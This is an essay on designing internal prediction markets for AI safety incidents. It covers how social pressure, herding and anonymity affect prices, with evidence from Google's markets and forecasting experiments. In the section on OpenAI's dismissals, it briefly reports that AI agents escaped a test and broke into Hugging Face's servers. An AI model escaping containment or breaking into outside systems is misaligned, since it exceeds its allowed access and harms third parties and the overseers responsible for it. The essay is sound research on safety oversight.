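Paying for agreement also makes it harder to tell whether participants agree because of their information or because of social pressure. Suppose all twenty participants settle on 2%. They may have no evidence of a higher risk, or Ines and two others may have some but expect the rest to stay at 2%. Those three earn more by keeping quiet, and a larger prize strengthens that incentive. Payoffs based on the outcome would instead reward them, in expectation, for acting on what they know, and more so with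 a larger prize. Herding becomes just as hard to identify, because paying for agreement also rewards participants who copy the group without thinking.

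## How social pressure enters the price

Social pressure changes a price by changing where people put their tokens, or whether they take part at all. When an outcome is unlikely, a few tokens make a large difference. Suppose that without pressure, 15 of the 20 participants would each buy one ticket on a serious incident and the other five would each buy five. Those are the 40 tickets that set the 2% price in the invented pool. Pressure can change this price even if the evidence stays the same. If the five worried people buy only one ticket each because they expect a manager to object, the price falls to 1%. If instead the 15 calm people buy three each because they don't want to look complacent in front of a safety team, it rises to 3.5%.

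### From the workplace to the price

People who think colleagues can find out who bought which tickets will buy only the ones they are willing to defend. Managers add to this pressure even without threatening anyone, because they decide pay and promotion. Anyone who expects a follow-up conversation like the ones after the Opus 4.6 survey can avoid it by giving the reassuring answer.

Loyalty can also discourage experts from betting on an incident, even when nobody is watching. An engineer who buys tickets on a serious incident is betting that her friends' safeguards will fail. Secrecy might change her bet if she believes the safeguards are weak but feels disloyal saying so, but it won't if loyalty makes her overestimate them.

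If a running total shows 90% of tickets on "no incident", everyone can see what a normal answer looks like. Even without a total, experts who trained together and read the same papers know which figures their peers would find naive. Social pressure also affects who takes part. If the exercise is voluntary, people who fear being identified can stay away, and the price will not reflect their evidence.

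Social pressure can push estimates up or down, depending on the workplace. In a company about to launch a product, a high estimate is probably more awkward to give. In a safety team, whose members may have taken the job because they worry about AI, an expert may find it harder to admit to putting the chance of a serious incident at 0.1% than at 5%.

### Cascades and conformity

People can also follow a majority for good reasons. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low, and each of the 20 has one piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They take turns saying which they think is more likely. If the first two say "low", the third should say "low" even if her own evidence points to "high", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so they all say "low" whatever their own evidence.

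This is a cascade. Everyone has acted reasonably, but the organiser has evidence from only two people, because the other 18 copied their answer. With these numbers, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If all 20 had answered without hearing one another, the majority would have been wrong about 3% of the time, counting half of the ties as errors.

Moving prices make cascades less likely. If the first two bets had raised the price of "low" to 84%, the third person, who now thinks "low" has a 70% chance, would do better to buy "high" at 16%. Her purchase would show the others that she had contrary evidence. But this works only if people interpret the earlier bets correctly, and in the laboratory pools bets still occasionally piled up on the wrong letter.

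In conformity, unlike in a cascade, the third person has weighed everything and still thinks the risk is high, but she says "low" because the first two speakers were her manager and her manager's deputy. A cheap ticket on "high" may not change her mind, since she isn't worried about losing tokens. Hiding the totals prevents cascades, but she may still guess what her manager wants to see. She is helped by hiding names, although people may still copy the totals if they can see them.

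### Optimism at Google

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Google, whose first internal market, Prophit, resembled a fixed-budget exercise. Every quarter, participants received equal amounts of a play currency called Goobles to trade claims on 25 to 30 questions. At the end of the quarter, Google turned their Goobles into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analyses 70,706 trades that 1,463 people made between April 2005 and September 2007.

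Prices were too favourable to the company. On questions with two answers, claims on the better outcome for Google traded at 46% on average but paid off only 20% of the time. The bias depended on the subject:

| Subject of the question | Markets | How far the best outcome for Google was overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, such as meeting a deadline | 38 | 21 points |
| Company news, such as opening an office | 22 | 18 points |
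| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points, possibly by chance |
| Outside news that affects Google | 42 | −10 points |

Employees were therefore too optimistic about what they and their colleagues controlled and too pessimistic about the outside world. A question about incidents at one's own company is similar to those in the first two rows.

Social pressure explains only part of the bias. The bias grew by about 4 points after a day when Google's shares rose by 2%, but the effect soon faded. A good day on the stock market is more likely to change people's mood than their fear of a manager. New employees were also more optimistic than others, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned how often projects run late.

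In Google's prediction markets, unlikely outcomes happened more often than their prices implied. This is the opposite of the long-shot bias seen at racetracks, where bettors overpay for unlikely winners. A straight line fitted to all the Google trades implies that a claim priced at 2% had a 6.6% chance of coming true. The line mainly reflects trades at much higher prices, so it is a poor guide for correcting a 2% price for a serious incident. Still, an organiser who lowers that 2% to allow for long-shot bias may be moving it in the wrong direction.

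### Neighbouring desks

Google also knew where its traders sat. A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be buying claims on an outcome than selling them if a colleague ten feet away already held some. A five-foot wall between desks made no difference, but people on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities. "Only 100 feet away, it's like a different city," Zitzewitz told a student newspaper, in The Dartmouth's *Google employees place bets, Zitzewitz analyzes data*.

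American staff changed desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare people's trades with those of their past, current and future neighbours. People's trades matched those of current and former neighbours, but hardly matched those of people who would sit near them three months later. The similarity therefore probably came from sitting together, not from managers seating like-minded people near each other.

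It is less clear whether neighbours were sharing information or conforming. People traded more like the colleagues they went to for advice, but not more like their friends. This suggests that the similarity came more from conversations about work than from a wish to fit in, though conformity could still play a part because some people care more about impressing an expert than a friend.

Either way, the organiser has fewer independent opinions than participants. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2 (an invented figure), averaging 20 estimates removes only as much random error as averaging about four independent ones. A safety team that shares a room could easily have a correlation that high.

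The traders weren't typical employees either. About 12% of them were on the company's poker mailing list, compared with 3% of all staff, and they were more likely to be programmers. An exercise that attracts people who enjoy betting may leave out a cautious colleague in customer support who has read all the complaints.

### Insiders and outsiders

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, returned to the Google data and added data from markets at Ford and a basic-materials company. At Google, people who worked on the project being forecast, and their friends, made about 10% of trades and tended to bet on good news. They may have been overconfident or wanted management to think well of the project. Experienced engineers at headquarters more often bet the other way and made more money.

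This is encouraging for a company with thousands of potential traders. But all 20 participants in the invented exercise are safety staff, so there may be no well-informed outsiders to bet against a bias they share.

The optimism at Google had largely disappeared by late 2007. Traders with poor results tended to drop out at both Google and Ford, and experienced traders bet against the biases. But Google settled its questions every quarter. When the questions are about rare incidents, the most worried participants nearly always lose, so they may gradually drop out. The price would then fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

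The basic-materials company's markets showed almost no bias. They covered outside events that employees couldn't influence, such as commodity prices, and 57 of the 58 people invited took part. Participants also had more practice, averaging 220 trades each. Any of these differences could explain the result. Ford's employees overestimated how well new car features would do with focus groups, but being optimistic in those markets always meant buying, so the data can't separate optimism from a preference for buying. The abstract of the final version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), mentions an optimism bias only at Google.

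Even though they were biased, Ford's markets had an average squared error 25% lower than its sales experts did, although a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the markets' error was 27% lower than that of forecasts derived from ranges set by product managers. Those comparisons covered sales and product demand, where the optimism in Google's markets was weakest.

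### Managers who would rather not know

One story from Google suggests that staff felt free to disagree. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a particular senior executive, and traders gave the next attempt a very low chance. An executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and everyone laughed. Management changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. But the story comes from people who ran the market, and the joke works only because an executive might expect flattery.

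Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior management had an internal market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects, which they can't name, became a well-known debacle. They suggest that managers may prefer vague measures of their own performance, may already know the bad news and not want it to spread, or may worry about creating inside information that could affect the share price. Google avoided questions on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

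Dan Schwarz, who later founded Google's second market, met similar resistance at Waymo, the self-driving car company. He collected engineers' forecasts of safety measures and showed them to senior managers. According to Schwarz in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, one vice-president objected that the forecasts would help the company's divisions share information, which his division was trying to restrict. No manager would support the project.

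Prophit closed in 2011, after Google failed to get regulators' approval for a public version. Schwarz returned to Google and launched the second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022, about 15,000 employees had bet on it. Schwarz reports the same optimism and the same similarity between neighbours, but gives no figures. Managers still rarely used the market. Those who planned Google's data centres mostly accepted that Gleangen would make their forecasts more accurate, but they cared more about being able to explain and adjust those forecasts. Schwarz partly blames himself for not learning what managers needed.

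Schwarz also concludes that forecasts about competitors cause almost none of these problems. A developer could therefore expect less resistance to a question about incidents across the industry, but its staff would know less about the answer. He adds that in 2024 an Anthropic employee announced an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers".

If managers can veto questions, the published prices will cover only the risks they are comfortable discussing, even if they don't influence any participant.

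### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

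OpenAI says that the three fired researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which the company's research leaders said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators.

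The researchers deny leaking anything and believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove her access to. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, adds that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear. OpenAI said their use of the messaging app Signal was unapproved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

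Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its findings. But staff deciding where to put tokens will act on what they think could happen to them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

OpenAI's employees also seem to have been able to speak freely, at least before October. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, and that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow AI development. Still, signing a petition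 with hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than being the only person to bet that next month's launch will go wrong.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the case could discourage honest bets. According to the letter, staff no longer know what is allowed. An employee whose worry rests on confidential logs might reasonably wonder whether placing a large bet would count as disclosing them, especially if an outside firm runs the exercise. The developer's written permission to use confidential information should therefore address that question too.

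### Anonymity in a group of 20

Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, expect anonymous markets to make better use of the available information. But leaving out names doesn't make an exercise anonymous among 20 colleagues. If the page updates after every purchase, anyone can compare successive totals, see that somebody bought 20 tickets on a serious incident at 4:10, and guess that it was Ines, who had just left a meeting about her logs. If the final total for that outcome is zero, everyone can see that none of their colleagues bought a ticket on it.

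Payments can also identify people. After a serious incident, the payroll department can tell from a $1,000 bonus who held 20 of the 40 tickets. Google's raffle exposed less, because traders got tickets for whatever Goobles they had left, so a prize revealed little about any one bet. But Google also published a ranking of its best traders, which a safety exercise shouldn't do.

If ticket holders are anonymous, nobody can ask someone with 20 tickets what they have seen, or check whether they own company shares. The organiser can recover some of this information by letting people attach unsigned notes to their tickets, though Ines's colleagues may recognise her logs if she describes them.

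### Sealed first allocations

The simplest protection against a visible majority is to hide the totals until everyone has placed their tokens. Nobody can then start a cascade or gain by waiting. People can still learn from one another if the organiser publishes the totals before a second round.

In a sealed round, people with no opinion can't copy the running total. The organiser can offer them a "follow the others" button, which places their tokens in the same proportions as everyone else's when the round closes.

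Whoever runs the program can still see the allocations when the totals are sealed. If the head of department's assistant runs it, Ines has little reason to feel safer.

### An outside operator

An outside firm can hold the names, run the program on its own servers and pay the prizes, but its contract matters more than its independence. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before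 any substantive conversation.

Such terms may make sense for protecting trade secrets, but they would ruin a token exercise. An operator should promise never to give the developer individual allocations, even during a leak investigation, and should tell participants that it can't promise to defy a court. The operator needs only names and token counts, not logs or model designs, so a developer has less reason to refuse the operator than to refuse a safety auditor.

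### Who takes part and what to publish

Equal budgets stop a vice-president from using more tokens than an analyst, but the analyst still knows who the vice-president is and may defer to them. Equal budgets also limit how far a few well-informed people can correct everyone else. Inviting people from several teams would help more. The developer could fill half of the 20 places with safety staff and the rest with engineers, security specialists and customer support staff who didn't build the product.

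A mixed group can still produce a good price by accident. If ten product engineers each hold back two tickets from a serious incident and ten safety researchers each add two, the total stays the same, but a different mix of people would change the price. Mixed teams also have less evidence in common, and the developer has to show confidential material to more people to keep them all well informed.

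Publishing only totals protects participants but hides how concentrated the tickets are. The operator could give a rough indication, such as whether fewer than five people hold most of the tickets on an outcome. Even that may reveal who holds them if everyone knows which three colleagues are worried, so the operator should tell participants exactly what it will publish before they start.

Finally, managers shouldn't be able to stop publication after seeing the price. The developer can agree on the questions in advance and have the operator send the results to the board and the safety team at the same time, on a fixed date. Some managers will refuse to run the exercise on those terms, but it is better to find that out before asking 20 people to risk answering honestly.

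## Testing whether a price reflects information or pressure

An organiser who hides names and totals can't tell from the price alone whether those safeguards worked. Finding out requires extra data, and the organiser has to plan how to collect it before anyone places a token.

### Four parts of an allocation

Suppose the number of tokens, out of 100, that a participant places on a serious incident is

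a = b + e + c + s

where b is the public baseline, e is the effect of private evidence, c is the effect of copying others and s is the effect of social pressure. Tom has no evidence and feels no pressure, so he places 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2 tokens. Ines has evidence worth 8 tokens, but she is so worried about her head of department that she holds all 8 back, and places 2 + 8 + 0 − 8 = 2.

With equal budgets, the price in a simple pool is the average of these allocations, so it equals the baseline plus the average effects of evidence, copying and pressure. An outsider can estimate the baseline, but that leaves one equation with three unknowns. If the baseline is 2%, a price of 2% could come from a team with nothing to report or from a team whose evidence adds 3 points while pressure subtracts 3.

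When people copy earlier allocations, one person's caution can spread to others who feel no pressure. Suppose 20 people take turns, and each person after the first places tokens halfway between their own view and the average of the earlier allocations. The first person's view then has a weight of 25% in the final price, and the last person's has 2.5%. If the first person shaded her answer to please a manager, a quarter of that change carries through to the price.

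The model leaves out payoffs, which can also make people's allocations differ from their beliefs. Most of the tests below compare people who face the same payoffs, so this distortion should affect both sides of each comparison about equally.

Private evidence depends on what people have read, copying on which totals they have seen, and pressure on who might learn their answer. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer on a sensitive topic only if they have someone in mind, think that person could work out their answer, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. An organiser can test for pressure by changing one of these conditions, keeping the evidence the same, and checking whether people allocate their tokens differently. This works less well for loyalty, because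 the person participants have in mind can be themselves, and they can't hide their answers from themselves.

### Checking prices against outcomes

One test is whether prices predict incidents better than the public baseline does. Before the exercise, someone with no access to the company writes down a probability for each claim. After settlement, the organiser checks whether the prices or this baseline gave the higher probability to what happened.

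For rare incidents this takes a very long time. Suppose the baseline is 2% on every claim and the price is 4%. Each incident doubles the odds that the price is the better forecast, and each claim that passes without one multiplies those odds by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 4%, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.04 ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per claim. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 3.0, so the organiser should expect to need about 380 independent claims. If the baseline is right instead, it takes about 470 to reach the same odds in its favour. A developer that settles 20 claims a year would wait 19 years for the first result, and longer if one faulty model can trigger several of the incidents.

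The test gives an answer sooner for more common events. Telling a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes about 68 claims, so a developer could run the test on short outages within a few years. But staff who feel free to predict outages may still be afraid to predict a disaster.

The result is also hard to interpret. A price that does no better than the baseline could come from a team that is afraid to report what it knows or from one that has no extra information. Errors that consistently favour the company, like the ones at Google, point towards pressure, though honest optimism would produce them too. A price can also beat the baseline while pressure is still distorting it. Suppose the true risk is 10% and the team knows this, but pressure lowers the price to 5%. If the baseline is 2%, the price is the better forecast even though it is only half the true risk.

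Beating the baseline doesn't prove that the staff had private information, because 20 people may use public information better than one outsider. A fairer test would compare the staff with 20 outsiders who place tokens under the same rules.

### Naming some participants

Random assignment is a more direct way to measure pressure. For each question, the operator picks ten of the twenty participants at random and tells them that the head of department will see their names and allocations. The operator tells the other ten that it will share only totals. The two groups should have the same evidence on average, so if nobody feels pressure, they should place about the same number of tokens on an incident. If people are afraid to seem alarmist, the named group will place fewer.

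Twenty people are far too few to test a single question. Suppose allocations have a standard deviation of 5 tokens. The difference between the averages of two groups of ten then has a standard error of 5 × √(2/10), or 2.2 tokens. The true gap has to be about 2.8 times that, or 6 tokens, for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If naming participants cut their average allocation from 4 tokens to 2, halving the price, the test would miss the effect about 85% of the time. Detecting a 1-token gap with the same 80% probability would take almost 400 people in each group.

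A crossover design can detect a smaller gap with the same 20 people. Each participant answers many questions, with a separate budget of 100 tokens for each, and is named for a random half of them. The organiser then compares each person's allocations when named with their allocations when not named, so a habit of placing more tokens on incidents than colleagues do doesn't affect the result. With 30 questions, and allocations that vary by 5 tokens around each person's usual level, the smallest gap the test can reliably find falls to about 1.1 tokens, or 1.7 if the effect of being named varies between people by 2 tokens.

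Naming people may also change how hard they think. Someone who expects to defend an answer may study the claim more carefully, while an anonymous participant may scatter tokens for fun. The organiser can check which outcomes differ between named and anonymous answers, since carelessness should add tokens to every unlikely outcome, while fear of looking alarmist should mainly remove them from the serious ones. Pressure may push product engineers and safety researchers in opposite directions, so it is worth making this comparison within each group, though each comparison then has fewer people.

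A gap of zero wouldn't rule out pressure, because participants may not believe the promise of anonymity. The closest evidence comes from a very different workplace, a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues telephoned 2,245 of its workers and asked whether their supervisors had harassed them. For a random group, the interviewers left out the questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor, which had little effect on how many people reported harassment. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, mentions a marginally significant rise in reports of physical harassment. A stronger form of protection, described below, raised the number of reports sharply, which shows that workers had been holding back and that leaving out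 the identifying questions did little to reveal it.

### Hiding the totals from some participants

To measure copying, the organiser can show the running totals for some questions and hide them for others. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, did something similar on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. They first looked at 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements, using the site's records of whether each user had looked at other people's forecasts beforehand. Users who had looked gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average of all forecasts was less accurate because early errors no longer cancelled out.

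People may look at others' forecasts because they know little themselves, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment. For randomly chosen companies, Estimize hid the existing forecasts from randomly chosen users, collected a blind forecast from each, then showed them the existing forecasts and let them revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate for ten, the average of the revised forecasts was better for two, and one was a tie. If neither method had an advantage, one or the other would still be better for at least ten of the twelve untied companies about 4% of the time. The result convinced Estimize to hide the forecasts permanently from November 2015, and Da and Huang report that its averages became more accurate over the following year.

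The study also found that some users had far more influence than others without being more accurate. When these users were too optimistic about a company, later forecasters followed them, and the mistake stayed in the average forecast. On a safety team, the influential people may also be senior, which would give others another reason to follow their mistakes.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a continuing debate over whether seeing other people's answers helps participants give sensible ones or causes herding. Most users can also roughly estimate a company's earnings, whereas an expert who has no idea whether the chance of a serious incident is 0.1% or 5% may gain more from seeing what colleagues think.

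The developer can measure copying without deceiving anyone. After a sealed first round with 20 people, the operator shows each participant the total for ten randomly chosen colleagues instead of all 19. These totals will often differ by a point or two. If those who saw 4% finish one token higher than those who saw 2%, participants are moving about halfway towards the total they see.

Herding and conformity both move people towards the total. People herd because their colleagues may know more, and they have the same reason to do so when nobody is watching. Conformity is copying to avoid standing out, so people have less reason for it when their names are hidden. If movement towards the total shrinks when the operator hides names, part of it was probably conformity.

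### Giving evidence to a random few

Laboratory researchers can judge a pool well because they know exactly what evidence each person has. In the experiments of Axelrod and colleagues, for example, the pool's favourite won less often in the first rounds of repeated pairs than in rounds without a repeat. The students' signals happened to be less informative in the repeated pairs, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the pool worked less well. A company that saw its pool's accuracy fall couldn't tell whether its staff had become more timid or had less evidence.

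An organiser can create a benchmark for the price by giving some participants real evidence. Suppose the developer has a new report on how its agents behaved in a test, and none of the 20 participants has read it. Outside reviewers read it first and judge how much it should raise or lower the probability of an incident. The organiser then gives it to five participants chosen at random. If the price reflects information, those five should move their tokens in the direction the reviewers expect, and the price should move the same way.

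If the five don't move, they may have disbelieved the report, misunderstood it or been afraid to act on it. Asking them privately for a probability helps show which. Someone who writes 10% on a form that only the operator will see, but places 2 tokens, has understood the report and is holding back for some other reason. That reason could be the payoffs rather than pressure, so the organiser should compare the gap between private probabilities and tokens with the same gap among people who received no report.

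Handing out reassuring reports as well as worrying ones is even more useful. Suppose the baseline for a common kind of incident is 20%. A worrying report that triples the odds should raise this to 43%, and a reassuring one that divides them by three should lower it to 8%. If reassuring reports move people to 8% but worrying ones move them only to 30%, something is weakening the response to bad news. Staff may find the worrying report less believable, but the reviewers have confirmed that the two reports are equally strong. This comparison doesn't work for an incident priced at 2%, because the reassuring report should lower it to 0.7%, which people with 100 tokens can't express.

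Participants who receive a report may also think the organiser wants them to react. Giving everyone else an equally long report on an unrelated subject reduces this problem. Recipients may also share the evidence with colleagues in the other group, which would make the two groups more alike and hide a real effect.

Nobody should withhold an urgent warning for an experiment, so the people responsible for the system must have the report before the exercise begins. The other participants should receive it as soon as everyone has allocated their tokens. The delay then does little harm, since it affects only who can use the report to win a prize.

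### Random trades

In a trading design, the organiser can learn how participants react to one another by making trades that contain no information. The organiser picks some questions at random, pushes the price up on half and down on the other half, and waits. Participants with firm opinions of their own should trade against these moves and bring the prices back, but if participants mostly copy, the prices should stay where the organiser put them.

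Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, tested this at racetracks by betting $500 or $1,000 on one of two horses with similar odds, then cancelling the bet before the race. The bets visibly changed the odds until he cancelled them. Other bettors put slightly more money on the horse he had backed, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer interprets this to mean that some bettors thought the large bet was informative and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. His 1996 working paper adds that he placed the $500 bets at a large track, and that the $1,000 bets at a smaller track gave the same result.

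Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got a very different result on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly raised the price by 5 points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone in 817 yes-or-no markets. The gap between the raised and lowered markets began at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

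Several differences could explain the contrast. Camerer withdrew his bets after about 12 minutes, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left their trades in place. A horse race is over within minutes, and regular bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be. A safety team's market resembles Manifold in these respects, but it would be smaller than most of the markets in the experiment. In Manifold markets with fewer traders than the median, prices moved only 17% of the way back in a week, compared with 33% in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus, another forecasting site, had the same question, perhaps because traders could check the price against an independent estimate. A published public baseline might give traders in a developer's market a similar check.

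If a price stays where a random push left it, traders haven't necessarily copied it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders with different beliefs and equal, limited funds, none of whom learned anything from the price. After a random push from 50% to 55%, the price went only about 40% of the way back, because correcting it further would have required traders to take more risk than they wanted. The same would happen with fixed budgets of tokens. A price that does return isn't proof of private evidence, since people who know only the public baseline can restore it.

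Random trades might also show whether staff are more reluctant to raise a price or to lower it. If they fear looking alarmist, they should be quick to undo an increase and slow to undo a decrease. Rasooly and Rozzi found no clear difference between the two directions, but Manifold's traders had no manager who might disapprove of their trades. With the market maker from the invented exercise, this comparison makes sense only for prices near 50%, since raising a low price takes far fewer tokens than lowering it by the same amount.

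The test also needs many questions. If a developer pushed 15 prices up and 15 down, and prices changed as much in a week as they did on Manifold, the test could reliably detect a remaining gap of about 5 points. That is enough to tell whether most of a 10-point gap had disappeared, but not whether a quarter of it had.

Rasooly and Rozzi obtained ethical approval and kept their trades small. In a follow-up with 110 markets that paid in a currency convertible to dollars, they spent about $16 per trade. A false price could do more harm inside a safety team than on a public website, because somebody might delay a warning or approve a launch because of it. The operator should tell participants beforehand that some trades will be random, refund anyone who loses tokens by following one, and never make random trades in a market whose price feeds into a decision. Announcing the trades will make participants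 a little more sceptical of price movements, so the test will understate how much they normally follow them.

### Matching trades with records

The company already keeps records of who opened which documents. An operator can replace the names with codes and compare these records with the times of trades. If private evidence moves the price, people should buy after they see the evidence and before it is disclosed to everyone else, as prosecutors allege the Google engineer did. If pressure moves the price, trades should instead follow events such as an announcement that the launch is on schedule.

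Suppose 5 of the 20 participants have opened a report on a failed test, and the next day three people, all of them among those five, buy claims on a serious incident. If reading and buying were unrelated, this would happen less than 1% of the time. But the report may have changed nothing, because people choose what to read, and someone who already worries about incidents is more likely both to open the report and to buy the claims. Da and Huang ran their experiment because of the same problem, and a developer can solve it the same way, by choosing at random who reads the report.

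The price change on the day a report is disclosed can also show whether participants held back evidence. If five participants read the report two weeks earlier and the price rises from 2% to 7% only when everyone else sees it, those five kept their evidence out of the price. They may have been afraid to use it, but they may also have been waiting to buy later or have thought that company rules forbade them from using the report.

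How long a price movement lasts is not a reliable sign of whether it reflects information, mood or pressure. In the Manifold experiment, trades chosen at random kept about three quarters of their effect for a week, so a purchase that does the same is no better evidence of information than a random trade. The effect of pressure can also last for as long as the manager who causes it stays in charge. An organiser who has run random trades can use them as a baseline to test whether purchases by people with access to evidence have longer-lasting effects.

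These records would be dangerous if misused, because they connect what a person read with how they bet. The operator should do the matching itself, publish only the overall result and then delete the link between codes and names.

### Why teams trade alike

An organiser who looks through the records will probably find that members of the same team place similar bets, as employees who sat near each other did at Google. Suppose five engineers on one team each place 8 tokens on a serious incident while everyone else places 2. The five may all have seen the same agent misbehave, or they may have been influenced by a manager who constantly talks about such incidents.

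In the model, if copying is absent and evidence and pressure are unrelated, the covariance between two people's allocations is

Cov(a₁, a₂) = Cov(e₁, e₂) + Cov(s₁, s₂)

Colleagues can spend their tokens similarly because they read the same logs or because they have the same manager, and either cause can produce the same degree of similarity. Teams usually share both, so the organiser needs people who share only one, such as an engineer who has moved to another department but still reads the same logs, or a new member of the team who hasn't read them yet. If people who share only the logs spend similarly, the similarity probably reflects evidence, which the organiser should count only once. If people who share only the manager spend similarly, it probably reflects pressure, although managers also tell their staff things that no log contains.

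### Secret answers about holding back

The organiser could also ask experts directly: "Did you place fewer tokens on a serious incident than you thought right because of how others might react?" But people who were afraid to place the tokens may be just as afraid to admit it. Survey researchers have developed several ways for people to answer such questions without revealing their individual answers.

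In a list experiment, half the participants receive a list of harmless statements, such as "I read the definitions twice", and report only how many are true of them. The other half receive the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, the organiser estimates that the sensitive statement is true of 30% of people, without knowing which ones.

A list experiment hides each person's answer but adds a lot of random error. With 2,000 respondents, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 people gets closer to the truth than a direct question only if dishonesty shifts the direct answers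 by more than 5.6 points. The shift has to be about 16 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the dishonesty. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the shift was typically under 10 points. It was larger, about 14 points on average, for questions on which people might overstate their support for an authoritarian government. A list experiment wouldn't be useful for a safety team of 20, because its standard error would be around 40 points.

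Randomised response uses dice. Each participant rolls one in private, answers "yes" after a 1 or a 2, and otherwise tells the truth. A "yes" then proves nothing about any individual. If a share π of people have to say "yes" whatever the truth, the organiser estimates the true share as

(share who answered "yes" − π) / (1 − π)

Participants can undermine the dice method because they control the dice. Someone afraid of a "yes" can say "no" after rolling a 1, and when enough people do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Boudreau and colleagues argue that this makes both dice and lists a poor choice for a workplace that will ask the same people repeatedly.

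In their alternative, which they call hard garbling, the survey software changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes", so respondents don't have to roll dice. Everyone knows that the software does this. At the garment manufacturer, the interviewers used a rate of about 20%. The estimated share of workers who reported physical harassment rose from 1.5% under direct questioning to 5.7%, and the share for sexual harassment rose from 1.8% to 7.7%. Reports of threatening behaviour, which is less shameful to admit, rose from 9.9% to about 13.5%. This is strong evidence that fear of exposure can hide most of a problem at work, but the workers were reporting things that had happened to them, not making forecasts.

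The method also suits small groups better, because the software can fix the exact number of answers that it marks for changing instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose that 6 of the 20 participants held back tokens and all of them admit it under each method:

| Method | Standard error of the estimated 30% |
|---|---|
| List experiment | About 40 points |
| Die, with "yes" after a 1 or 2 | 13 points |
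| Software marks each answer with a 20% chance | 9 points |
| Software marks exactly 4 of the 20 answers | 5 points |

Under the last method, a leaked "yes" would be genuine about 68% of the time, which may not reassure a nervous participant. Marking half of the answers would lower that share to 46% but double the standard error to about 11 points. Participants also have to trust the software, so the outside operator should run it.

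The answers show how many people placed fewer tokens than seemed right, but not how many fewer. They also don't count anyone who adjusted without noticing. The organiser should also ask whether people placed more tokens than seemed right, since pressure on a safety team can have that effect too.

### Choosing and combining tests

| Test | Pattern if the price reflects information | Pattern if it reflects pressure | Main confound |
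|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with outcomes | Prices beat the public baseline | Errors favour the answer managers want | Forecasting skill, honest optimism |
| Name some participants | Named and anonymous allocations match | Named people move towards the safe answer | Care taken when named, distrust of anonymity |
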